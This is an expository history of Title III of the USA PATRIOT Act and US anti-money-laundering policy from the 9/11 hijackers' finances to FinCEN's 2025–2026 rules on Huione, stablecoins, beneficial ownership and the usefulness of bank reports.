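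Most of the wired money came from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and kept the hijackers' funds in a laundry bag at home. He sent his first transfer, of $5,000, through an exchange house that asked for identification and copied his work ID, which helped the FBI identify him after the attacks. He then switched to an exchange house that did not ask for identification, and mostly used false names. Between July and September 2000 he sent $10,000, $9,500, $20,000 and $70,000 to a SunTrust Bank account in Florida that belonged to Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi, the plot's leaders in the United States. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who directed the plot from abroad, worried that the $70,000 would attract attention. Ali was not worried because computer companies in Dubai often moved that much.

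All four payments reached Florida through the exchange house's correspondent account at Citibank. So some of the money for the attacks passed through the kind of account that Levin's staff had spent a year investigating. Title III's extra checks on such accounts might have led Citibank to notice that the exchange house let people send money without identification, but Citibank would not have learned from them what Ali's payments were for.

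The hijackers opened their US accounts in their own names, with passports and other identity documents. The Commission staff found no evidence for press reports that they had used false Social Security numbers. In some cases a bank employee had filled in the Social Security number field with the customer's date of birth or visa number. The hijackers could probably have opened accounts under the 2003 identification rule too, because they used their real identities.

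The hijackers aroused suspicion at a US bank once, in June 2001, when al Shehhi tried to cash a $2,180 check at a SunTrust branch using identity documents that gave different addresses. The manager refused and sent other branches a routine warning about possible fraud. SunTrust had no evidence of a crime and did not consider telling the government. No financial institution filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have, and that the existing controls had not failed, because they "were never designed to detect or disrupt transactions of the type".

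Other parts of Title III had even less to do with the plot. Congress had been eager to regulate hawala dealers in October 2001, but the staff found no sign that the hijackers had received money through them, though al-Qaeda often used hawala to move money from the Gulf to Pakistan and Afghanistan. The staff's account of the plot also doesn't include a shell bank, a bribed official or a private account of $1 million.

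### Unknown terrorists and known suspects

The 9/11 Commission staff explained the mismatch between the law and the attack by noting that a launderer's cash looks out of place in a bank account, whereas a terrorist cell needs little money and spends it on rent, food and travel.

Groups that raise money for terrorism may handle far larger sums, but to a bank they look like charities. The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the government designated a supporter of terrorism in 2002, reported sending $3.7 million overseas in 2000. Much of its money went to places such as Bosnia, Kashmir and Chechnya, where genuine aid groups were also working. If a charity like this diverted money to terrorists, it would probably do so abroad, where an American bank could not see it.

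Investigators and banks tried to draw up a profile of a terrorist customer. The FBI noticed that the hijackers had come to banks in groups, called themselves students, received wires from the Emirates, and spent heavily on flight schools and first-class airfare. A profile based on these details might catch a second plot exactly like the first. The New York Clearinghouse, a group of the largest banks, worked with investigators for two years on a more general profile and concluded that it could not be done. The staff feared that banks without a good profile would fall back on religion or nationality, which they thought would be unfair and useless because the vast majority of Muslim and Arab customers had nothing to do with terrorism.

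A bank can do much more when the government already has a name. Before the attacks, the government already suspected two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, of working for al-Qaeda inside the country. They had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks, and used them until 10 September. If the FBI had found these accounts in August 2001, the staff argue, it could have traced the whole team that hijacked American Airlines Flight 77:

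1. Debit card payments for hotel rooms would have shown where the two men were staying.
2. On 27 August al Hazmi used his card to buy Flight 77 tickets for himself and his brother Salem, the third hijacker.
3. Hani Hanjour, the pilot, had opened a savings account at the same bank and the same time as al Hazmi, and had given the same address.
4. Majed Moqed, the fifth man, had done likewise with al Hazmi at another New Jersey bank in July.

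As the staff acknowledge, nobody can know whether agents could then have stopped the attacks. In 2001 they would have struggled even to begin, because they had no practical way to ask thousands of banks about a name. An agent who thought of looking for bank accounts would probably have called a few contacts at large banks, but these men used small ones.

Section 314(a) dealt with exactly this problem, but it might still have been too slow. If the FBI had sent FinCEN the two names on 28 August 2001, the day after al Hazmi bought the tickets, banks would have had until 11 September to reply under the ordinary 2003 deadline. Agents would then have needed a subpoena to see the card payments. To get replies sooner, they would have had to treat the request as an emergency, for which the Treasury sometimes required answers within two days.

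The FBI had also built a faster route through its new Terrorist Financing Operations Section, which kept a list of senior people at banks, brokers and card companies whom it could reach on nights and weekends, and served them with subpoenas at once. The section's recently retired founder told the staff that the FBI would now find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". He was judging his own work, but the staff agreed that the men would probably have been easy to find. The route relied on existing legal powers, so the FBI could have set it up before 2001 without Title III. It had not done so, and had no headquarters unit for terrorist financing cases. Another part of the 9/11 Commission study attributes the FBI's inaction to its belief that such cases were too hard to prove, and attacks too cheap for the cases to matter much.

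The identification rule supports this kind of search, because a bank can't find a suspect by name if he opened his account under a false one. The rule would have added little in al Mihdhar's case, since he had used his real name, but it might matter more with a future suspect who does not.

Section 314(a) is therefore the part of Title III that best fits the attack, and it was among the newest. The provisions that Levin, Leach and LaFalce had prepared over the previous two years, on shell banks, private banking and special measures, were mostly aimed at drug money and corruption, which their sponsors had never hidden. Even so, the Commission staff believed that bank scrutiny made fundraising riskier and more expensive for terrorists by forcing them to do it in secret, though nobody could measure the effect.

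At the House hearing, Oxley described the study as mostly favorable to the Patriot Act. Hamilton was more careful, saying that stopping the flow of money to al-Qaeda had "proved to be essentially impossible", but that following the money was a good way to find terrorists and disrupt their plots.

### The Las Vegas investigation

Section 314(a) covers money laundering as well as terrorism, and investigators used it for both from the start. Between February and October 2003 they used it in 167 cases, 107 for money laundering and 60 for terrorism, according to federal figures that Stanton obtained. Starr said some of the laundering cases resembled earlier ones that had later turned out to involve terrorist financing.

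Nobody suggested this about the case that made the provision famous. In Las Vegas, the FBI was investigating whether Michael Galardi, who owned strip clubs, had paid off local politicians. In November 2003 an FBI spokesman confirmed to the Las Vegas Sun that agents had used the Patriot Act to get financial information. The newspaper's sources said the information concerned the chairwoman of the Clark County Commission and five other current or former officials. Ashcroft "didn't tell Congress that he needed the Patriot Act to raid nudie bars," the ACLU's Laura Murphy told The Washington Times (2003).

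In October 2001 Oxley promised that his committee would not throw in the kitchen sink. Shelley Berkley, a Nevada Democrat who had voted for the Act, later said she had never meant it to be "a kitchen sink" for powers the FBI had wanted for decades. Mark Corallo, a Justice Department spokesman, replied that a tool good enough to use against terrorists was good enough to use against other criminals. He added that the department "had nothing to do with those provisions" and that they had come from Sarbanes.

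The law's text plainly allowed this use, though the critics had a fair complaint about how politicians had presented the law. A bribery case was also closer to what Levin had been investigating since 1999 than the September 11 plot was.

Both sides were less reliable on how section 314 worked. The ACLU said the FBI had served two stockbrokers with subpoenas under it, but the section does not provide for subpoenas. Agents more likely used it to find out which firms the suspects dealt with and then served ordinary subpoenas. Corallo claimed the government could not get records under the Act without a federal judge's authority. But a section 314(a) search does not involve a judge, and prosecutors can issue grand jury subpoenas themselves, as they had in the *Miller* case.

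The Las Vegas case also showed that a suspect's name can leak when it is sent to thousands of firms. Michael Mack, a city councilman, was one of the officials in the newspaper report. His lawyer said it was the first he had heard of any investigation into Mack's finances, and accused either the FBI or a financial firm of an illegal leak. The *Las Vegas Sun* reported that the court documents prosecutors released on the first indictments did not mention Mack. Another leak occurred in a New York terrorism case in March 2003, when the *New York Post* phoned the suspects to ask why the FBI was interested in them. The Commission staff mention both leaks and date the Las Vegas one to October 2002, but FinCEN had not sent out any requests by then, so they probably meant 2003. The FBI responded to the leaks by weighing the risk of another before each request.

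The same argument came up again in 2026, when Talking Points Memo reported on emails from a case against 15 people who had protested against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. Federal agents had made a section 314(a) request during an investigation they classed as terrorism. The emails do not show whose names the agents submitted.

### Reading SWIFT messages

The government's best-known program for following terrorist money did not depend on Title III. Soon after the attacks, the Treasury began using administrative subpoenas to obtain records of international payments from SWIFT, the interbank message network. It issued them under the existing emergency powers law that Bush had used for his freeze order of 24 September 2001. The program stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

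A week later *Newsweek* reported that investigators had also accessed over 28,000 financial records inside the country in four years, under a "little known provision" of the Patriot Act. Talking Points Memo quotes the article without naming the provision, which was presumably section 314(a). The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the SWIFT program had produced results, but that terrorists had learned some of the government's methods and were relying more on couriers.

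### What happened to the review clause

From 1 October 2004, section 303 allowed Congress to end Title III by joint resolution. Congress passed no such resolution and instead repealed section 303 through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Bush signed on 17 December 2004.

The one-sentence repeal appears in the *United States Statutes at Large* as section 6204, "Repeal of review", among several pages of technical corrections to Title III. Other corrections fixed section 325's reference to a section that did not exist and a wrong letter in section 319. Another, two sections before the repeal, corrected the name of the law in section 303, the review clause that was being repealed. Congress backdated all these changes to 26 October 2001, the day the Act became law.

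Another part of the same law required the Treasury to make financial firms report certain cross-border electronic transfers, if the Treasury found this reasonably necessary and FinCEN had the technology to handle the reports.

The surveillance powers in Title II were due to expire on 31 December 2005, which forced Congress to debate them again. Barney Frank of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on Oxley's committee, had told the August 2004 hearing that that debate would be the time to add protections for people the government had wronged. He mentioned people who needed the Treasury's permission to hire a lawyer after it had frozen their assets. Title III had no expiry date, so its critics would have to persuade Congress to reopen it.

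## Growth and retreat, 2005 to 2026

Congress did not repeal Title III after 2005. The Treasury used its powers under the law against targets unconnected to the September 11 plot, starting with a small bank in Macau, the Chinese casino territory near Hong Kong.

### Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was a family-controlled bank with eight branches. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named it a primary money laundering concern under section 311 and proposed the fifth special measure, which would bar US banks from holding accounts for it. The Treasury accused the bank of serving North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and of helping North Korean agents secretly move millions of dollars in cash.

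This was only a proposal, and US banks could legally have kept dealing with Banco Delta Asia for another year and a half. But depositors withdrew about $133 million, or 34 per cent of all deposits, within six days, according to the bank's lawyers. The South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table* reports that more than $130 million left in a single trading day. The Macau authorities took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, according to *In the News*, a 2007 briefing by the National Committee on North Korea. The frozen accounts held about $25 million.

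Foreign banks also cut ties with the bank. FinCEN noted in its final rule of March 2007, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, that the bank said many correspondents in North America, Europe and Asia had dropped it after the accusation. The bank also said it no longer had an account in the United States. If so, US banks had no accounts left to close under the final rule. By July 2006 the bank had roughly $205 million in assets, about half of what its deposits alone must have been before the run.

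A correspondent bank had little reason to wait for the final rule, because it earned little from a small bank in Macau and US regulators might later ask why it had kept the account. The comment period that normally comes before the fifth measure offered little protection, since publishing the proposal caused most of the damage.

The accusation also had effects the Treasury wanted. By April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, encouraged by a Treasury advisory and visits from Treasury officials. Macau passed new laws against money laundering and terrorism that month, and later set up an office to collect reports of suspicious transactions. But North Korea suspended its part in the six-country talks on its nuclear program until Washington lifted what it called sanctions.

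In May 2007, the bank's chairman and main owner, Stanley Au, argued in *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (Au, 2007) that FinCEN had reviewed more than 300,000 pages of documents without citing a specific example of a North Korean customer laundering money through the bank. North Korean business brought in about 7 per cent of the bank's revenue, and the bank had more than 40,000 ordinary retail accounts. Au also said that he had reported counterfeit dollars to the police in 1994 and offered to stop taking North Korean cash, but that US agents had asked him to continue because another bank might be less cooperative.

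Au's strongest complaint was about procedure. FinCEN justified the final rule mainly by saying that the old owners might regain control and return to their old habits, a concern it had not mentioned in 2005. Au was defending his own bank, and FinCEN relied on classified evidence that outsiders can't check. Congress had allowed this in a 2003 law that lets the Treasury show such evidence to a judge in private, much as Phil Gramm had suggested in 2001.

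Returning the money proved harder than freezing it. The United States agreed to the release of the whole $25 million to get the nuclear talks moving, although the Treasury had at first considered only about $12 million legitimate. No commercial bank would accept the funds directly from Banco Delta Asia. In June 2007 the money went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a Russian commercial bank, which sent it on to North Korea. Critics saw the release as proof that the Treasury's action had been a bargaining chip. The banks' refusals show at least that the government could not easily persuade banks to ignore a warning it had given them.

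The bank itself stayed under the rule for 13 years. FinCEN's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)* (2020) lists two petitions that the agency rejected in 2007, a third that it took almost nine years to reject, and a lawsuit that began in 2013. FinCEN repealed the measure in August 2020 to settle the lawsuit, without clearing the bank. Less than a year earlier, it had found that the bank's controls were still inadequate. The agency agreed to reassess the bank and to disclose its own unclassified evidence if it proposed new measures.

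### From a Latvian bank to a Cambodian network

The Treasury never needed a final rule against ABLV, a commercial bank in Riga. FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against it in February 2018. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. Its shareholders then voted to wind it up. FinCEN later withdrew both the finding and the proposal.

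Courts have only occasionally slowed the Treasury. In 2015 a federal judge temporarily blocked a section 311 rule against FBME, a Tanzanian bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, partly because FinCEN had not given the bank enough of the unclassified evidence. FinCEN reissued the rule with more explanation, and a court upheld it.

Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh, was a harder target. It ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace. According to a blockchain analysis firm that FinCEN cites, merchants on the marketplace sold money laundering services, and scam operators could buy electric batons and electronic shackles to use on captive workers. Huione also issued a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and advertised it as "unfreezable".

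FinCEN accused Huione in May 2025 and finalised the fifth measure that October. Its *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) estimates that the group received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37.6 million from thefts by North Korean hackers and about $300 million from online scams. The $4 billion is hard to check because those two amounts make up less than a tenth of it and much of the underlying analysis is not public. Even the two itemised amounts would be serious for a business that had admitted its customer checks were "seriously insufficient".

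The accusation hurt Huione. Telegram, the messaging service that hosted its marketplace, reportedly banned it shortly afterwards, and the marketplace announced that it would close. But it sent its customers to a similar marketplace in which it had bought a stake. Between 1 May and 17 June 2025, more than $10 billion in one stablecoin still moved through Huione's digital wallets, counting all transactions, legal or not.

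Banco Delta Asia needed other banks to deal in dollars, but Huione could move much of its money without them. FinCEN found that Huione had no physical presence or substantial customer business in the United States. It also found three Huione companies on its register of money services businesses, two of which apparently used a mail-forwarding address in Denver.

Huione's payment company had lost its Cambodian licence by March 2025, before FinCEN's accusation. In June a company called H-Pay appeared on the central bank's list of licensed payment firms, and by November its name had replaced Huione's on the old company's headquarters. When H-Pay also suffered a run, customers found a note on the door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". In June 2026, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed adding H-Pay and any other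 "successor entity" to the rule, which has been in force since November 2025. The comment period closed on 27 July.

### Virtual currency

Huione's exchange came under US definitions because of guidance FinCEN issued in 2013, which treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters. These businesses had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, but people who only used virtual currency to buy things did not. FinCEN presented the guidance as an interpretation of existing rules, so it needed neither a vote in Congress nor a public comment period.

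Part of the legal basis came from section 359 of Title III, which had extended the Bank Secrecy Act to networks that move money outside the conventional financial system, in order to cover hawala dealers. FinCEN used almost the same words about Huione in 2025. Section 359's wording was broad enough to include cryptocurrency, though few members of Congress can have had it in mind in 2001, seven years before anyone proposed Bitcoin. In January 2021 Congress wrote "value that substitutes for currency" into the statute itself, which largely settled whether it covered cryptocurrency.

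FinCEN then proposed to go further in three ways:

- In October 2020 it and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for keeping identifying details about cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN proposed the same for its rule on passing those details to the next institution. Both changes would have covered cryptocurrency.
- In December 2020 it proposed records and reports on some payments involving "unhosted" wallets, which people control themselves without a company in between.
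- In 2023 it proposed using section 311 against cryptocurrency mixing, which combines payments from many people to hide who paid whom. The proposal targeted a whole class of transactions instead of a country or a bank.

None of the three proposals became a rule. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) withdrew the ones on wallets and mixing "as part of the Trump Administration's deregulatory agenda". The mixing rule was meant to fight ransomware, as Pape notes in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (2026). The $250 plan ended on 9 November, EconoTimes reported in *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), and both thresholds remain at $3,000. The 2013 interpretation still stands, so exchanges' duties have not changed.

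### Who owns the customer

The customer identification rule of 2003 required banks to verify the identity of a company that opened an account, but not to find out who owned or controlled it. In May 2016 FinCEN issued a rule on beneficial owners. From May 2018, it required banks, brokers, mutual funds and futures firms to identify anyone who owned 25 per cent or more of a company, and one person who controlled it. These institutions had to verify the identities of the people the company named, but could usually take its word that these people owned or controlled it.

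The rule also required firms to understand the "nature and purpose" of each customer relationship, use this to develop a risk profile, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions. These requirements applied to ordinary customers as well as companies. Of the five duties in the 1998 know-your-customer proposal, only a general duty to find out where a customer's money came from was still missing. Most of the proposal, which the public and the Senate had rejected, was now law through two regulations and the older duty to report suspicious transactions.

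The ACLU had therefore been largely right in 2000 when it warned that regulators could bring the rule back. FinCEN answered that it was only writing down what regulators already expected. That fairly described what good banks did, and regulators had said much the same in 1998, but this time they had statutory backing from section 352.

A decade later, on 19 November 2026, FinCEN proposed a change, not yet adopted, that would stop requiring firms to collect and verify the same ownership information every time an existing business customer opens another account. According to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, the existing rule covers 14,554 institutions and about 5.46 million account openings by companies and similar entities a year. The title overstates the change if that figure includes new customers, because a bank would still have to identify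 a company's owners the first time.

### Why the ownership register took until 2021

Without a government record, a bank cannot independently check what a company says about who owns it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, 19 years after Title III, created a confidential FinCEN register to which most small companies had to report their owners.

Carl Levin had introduced a bill in 2008 to reveal companies' owners. The delay has several likely causes, though it is hard to say how much each mattered.

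One difference is who would have to do the work. Title III imposed most of its duties on financial firms, which already had compliance staff and regulators. An ownership register would affect tens of millions of small businesses. It would also involve the states, which create companies under their own laws, and Delaware earns a good deal of money from doing so. State officials, the American Bar Association and the main small-business lobby all opposed versions of the bill.

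The September 11 attacks also gave little support to a register of company owners. The hijackers had opened personal accounts in their own names, so nobody could argue that knowing the owners of a Delaware company would have exposed them. The Panama Papers, files leaked from an offshore law firm, made hidden ownership front-page news in 2016 and were embarrassing, but they created far less pressure than there had been in October 2001.

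Then the banks changed their position. The 2016 rule required them to collect ownership information themselves, so a government register could save them work or at least give them something to check their information against. The House passed a bill in October 2019 by 249 votes to 173, a much narrower margin than the near-unanimous vote of October 2001. The following year, supporters put a version of it into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump vetoed the defence bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto.

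The register had a long-prepared text and a bill it could be attached to, but no sudden disaster to prompt it. Kingdon's theory allows for this, since a policy window can also open on a predictable date, such as a budget deadline. But it was a weak start for a law that would affect so many people, most of whom first heard of it when they had to comply.

### The register's near-abolition

Reporting began in January 2024. That March a federal judge in Alabama ruled the Act unconstitutional, and in December a judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. But the Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, and an appeals court reversed the Alabama decision in December 2025.

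By then the Treasury had reversed its position. In March 2025 it issued an interim rule that effectively ended US companies' duty to report their beneficial owners, according to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country generally still have to report, but they don't have to include their American owners. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9 per cent.

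Congress did not repeal the Act. The Treasury relied on a clause that lets its Secretary exempt types of company, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Congress presumably meant the clause for exceptions, so using it to exempt nearly every company is questionable. The law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* warns that the exemption may not be final for domestic companies. A court could find that the Treasury exceeded its power, or a later Secretary could withdraw the exemption.

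Either would have to start almost from nothing. The U.S. Treasury also announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026) that it would delete the information Americans had already reported.

The change leaves banks roughly where they were in 2018. They must ask companies about their owners, with no government record to check the answers against. If FinCEN adopts its November proposal, they will also ask less often. Supporters of the exemption can point out that honest small businesses no longer have to send their owners' details to a federal database, but the change also makes it easier for a dishonest company to use a front man.

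### New duties during the retreat

The same administration has also extended financial surveillance. Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027. It brings stablecoin issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they must identify customers, report suspicious transactions and run compliance programs. They must also be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it, so a licensed issuer could not offer a token like Huione's.

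Unlike small-business owners, much of the stablecoin industry wanted the law that applied to it. The Act gave issuers a legal status that banks and investors could rely on, and imposed the duties in exchange.

A stablecoin issuer may know who buys a token from it but not who holds the token after the buyer passes it on. The New York bank that could not see who owned Delmar Trading had much the same problem. In June 2026 FinCEN and the banking and credit union agencies proposed limiting identification to an issuer's direct customers. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered a duty to check everyone unfeasible. In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026).

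The OCC, which supervises national banks, finished most of its stablecoin rules in October 2026. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate set of rules that it will write with the Treasury (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

FinCEN has also demanded many more cash reports near the Mexican border. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Some of the businesses sued, and federal judges in both states blocked the order for them. FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions at Border Money Services*, describes a September 2026 order that covers transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

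Title III limits such orders to 180 days, so the latest one should expire by about March 2027 unless FinCEN renews it. FinCEN therefore has to reconsider the policy regularly, but so far it has mostly changed the threshold and the places covered.

### Investment advisers and compliance programs

FinCEN first proposed a compliance rule for investment advisers in 2003, but no adviser has yet had to follow one. It withdrew that proposal in 2008, made another in 2015, and adopted a rule in August 2024. The rule would have made many advisers run compliance programs and report suspicious transactions from January 2026, but FinCEN has postponed the start to 1 January 2028 and said it would reconsider the rule's scope.

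In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a general rewrite of the compliance rules for firms that are already covered. FinCEN wants these firms to spend more effort on higher risks and less on lower ones. The proposal would stop examiners and auditors from replacing a firm's reasonable judgment with their own, and would make federal bank supervisors consult FinCEN before taking significant action against a bank's program.

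Banks would still need a compliance officer, training and an independent audit. The larger change is that FinCEN would have more influence over whether a program is judged good enough, and ordinary bank examiners would have less. Comments closed on 9 June, and three banking agencies proposed matching rules, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026). The new rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued the final version, so they could not bind anyone before the middle of 2027.

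The retreat of 2025 and 2026 has mostly helped American companies, financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses. Foreigners and people near the border have benefited much less. The ownership register now covers only foreign companies. On 1 October 2026, four days before withdrawing its mixing proposal, FinCEN proposed to block transfers connected with a Russia-linked network that it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions.

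### Does the ratchet thesis fit?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grows in a crisis and does not fully shrink back afterwards. Wars and depressions create demand for action, so the government takes on new powers, and it gives up only some of them when the crisis passes. The agencies and businesses that benefit defend the rest, courts have often approved them, and the public has got used to them. Higgs compared the outcome with where government would have been without the crisis, not with where it had been before, and he cared more about the government's authority than its budget.

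A fair test has to separate powers that Congress granted in 2001 from those that came later. It also has to separate reversals from withdrawn proposals, which never gave the government any power.

| Kind of change | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in 2001, used later | Special measure against Huione (2025) | In force; FinCEN has proposed adding H-Pay |
| Granted in 2001, used later | 180-day cash-reporting orders near the border | Latest order dates from September 2026 |
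| Growth by guidance or regulation | Virtual currency exchanges (2013) | In force |
| Growth by guidance or regulation | Customers' beneficial owners (2016) | In force; FinCEN has proposed ending repeat checks |
| Growth by guidance or regulation | Investment advisers (2024) | Postponed to 2028 |
| Growth by later statute | Company ownership register (2021) | Act still law; US companies exempt |
| Growth by later statute | Stablecoin issuers (2025) | Takes effect in January 2027; some rules unfinished |
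| Reversal | Measure against Banco Delta Asia | Repealed in 2020 |
| Reversal | Ownership reports by US companies | Ended in 2025, permanently by rule in 2026 |
| Withdrawn proposal | $250 threshold, unhosted wallets, mixing | Never took effect |

The thesis fits the 2001 Act itself well. Congress has repealed none of Title III's ten main working provisions, and the only notable early repeal was of the clause for reviewing them. The two reversals under section 311 ended particular cases but left the power intact, and FinCEN used it again on Huione.

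The duty to identify ordinary customers is the best evidence for a ratchet. It had almost no support in Congress before the attacks, and no serious campaign has threatened it since. The shell-bank ban is weaker evidence because it had a good chance of passing without the attacks.

But a law can also last because it works, or because nobody thinks it worth repealing. Higgs's thesis and these simpler explanations all predict that Title III would survive, so its survival isn't evidence for one over the others. The thesis also doesn't explain most of the later growth, since no national emergency led to the virtual currency guidance, the ownership rule or the GENIUS Act. At most, Title III made some of this growth easier by giving the Treasury broad definitions and powers. For instance, the 2016 rule benefited from section 352, but the ownership register needed its own Act.

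The register is also the clearest case against a cruder version of the thesis, that government never gives up a power. The Treasury gave up one that covered tens of millions of companies and promised to delete the data. This is consistent with Higgs's argument, since he expected some retreat and the register was not a crisis measure. The case suggests that surveillance powers are easier to reverse when they are new and unpopular with the people who have to comply.

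How Congress wrote the two laws probably mattered as well. The shell-bank ban applies directly to banks, and the Treasury has no general power to lift it. The Corporate Transparency Act gave the Treasury Secretary the power to add exemptions, and the Secretary used it to exempt almost everyone.

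## What the system has achieved and what it has cost

In October 2001, while Congress was finishing Title III, Jimmy Gurulé of the Treasury told a conference of bankers and lawyers that the government received about 13 million currency transaction reports a year. He said that many were unnecessary and that investigators were "inundated by more information than they can sometimes process". The Los Angeles Times reported that banks were also filing about 130,000 suspicious activity reports a year, and said officials might soon cut back the currency transaction reports.

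The number of reports filed each year rose instead. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the twelve months to September 2025. That was about two thirds more currency transaction reports than in 2001, and 37 times as many suspicious activity reports.

### Why the totals grew

In 2001 the duty to report suspicious activity fell almost entirely on banks and similar institutions. Brokers, money transmitters, casinos, futures firms, mutual funds, insurers and mortgage lenders later came under the same duty, and FinCEN's 2013 guidance extended it to virtual currency exchanges.

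These newcomers explain only about half of the increase. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a consultancy's summary of FinCEN data, counts 4.1 million reports in calendar 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. That is about 17 times the 2001 total. The 4.1 million is well below FinCEN's 4.8 million, and the gap is too large to be explained by the slightly different twelve-month periods the two totals cover. The 2022 figures show a similar gap, so FinCEN's annual review probably counts some filings that its public statistics leave out.

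Banks have good reason to report too much. A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine, while one that reports an innocent customer loses only some staff time, since the law protects it from being sued. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, suggests that banks file many reports out of obedience to the rules or "fluctuating terror" of punishment more than a belief that the police should act. Growth in fraud could also explain some of the reports, as could software that catches patterns a teller would miss. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, conclude that the available data can't separate these causes.

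Inflation probably explains much of the growth in cash reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of the reports in every year since 2014.

### How investigators use the reports

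GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. More than 72 per cent said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or expand an existing case. According to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, 59 per cent had used the reports to start or assist new investigations. The survey is the best evidence that the reports are useful, although it relies on respondents' own accounts.

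FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence. About 91 per cent of respondents who searched the reports called them valuable, but only about 1,400 users answered. FinCEN warns in a footnote that the response rate was below 80 per cent and that nobody analysed whether non-respondents differed from respondents. FinCEN also counts almost 64 million searches in fiscal 2025, but about 61 million of those came from agencies that combine the reports with their own databases, so the total is a poor measure of how often a person read a report.

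IRS criminal investigators publish the most detailed figures. According to the IRS (2026), they searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and almost 89 per cent of investigations had a report on the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent started from a report.

The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence that the reports helped, because someone who runs a busy restaurant may generate currency transaction reports every week whether or not he cheats on his taxes. To show that they helped, the IRS would have to compare its suspects with similar people it did not investigate. Its 98 per cent conviction rate has the same problem, because the agency does not compare it with the rate in cases without reports.

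The 11.7 per cent figure is more informative. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says this share has fallen for four years in a row. Its researcher Nicholas Anthony put the number of such investigations at 275 in testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Anthony (2026)). FinCEN attributes 9.2 per cent of them to currency transaction reports, or about 25 IRS investigations from a year's 21.5 million cash reports. Anthony compares the 275 with all 28.7 million Bank Secrecy Act reports filed that year, which is unfair because hundreds of other agencies also use the reports. The FBI says it arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025, but does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

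GAO found that between 2014 and 2023 agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed in that period. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, collected data from 19 of its members on their work in 2017 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, as did an average of 0.44 per cent of cash reports.

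The institute wants lighter rules, and its measure misses much of the reports' usefulness. An investigator can learn what he needs from a report without contacting the bank. An unread report may also become useful years later, if its subject becomes a suspect, and nobody can predict which reports will. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a large archive, but it would justify an archive of any size.

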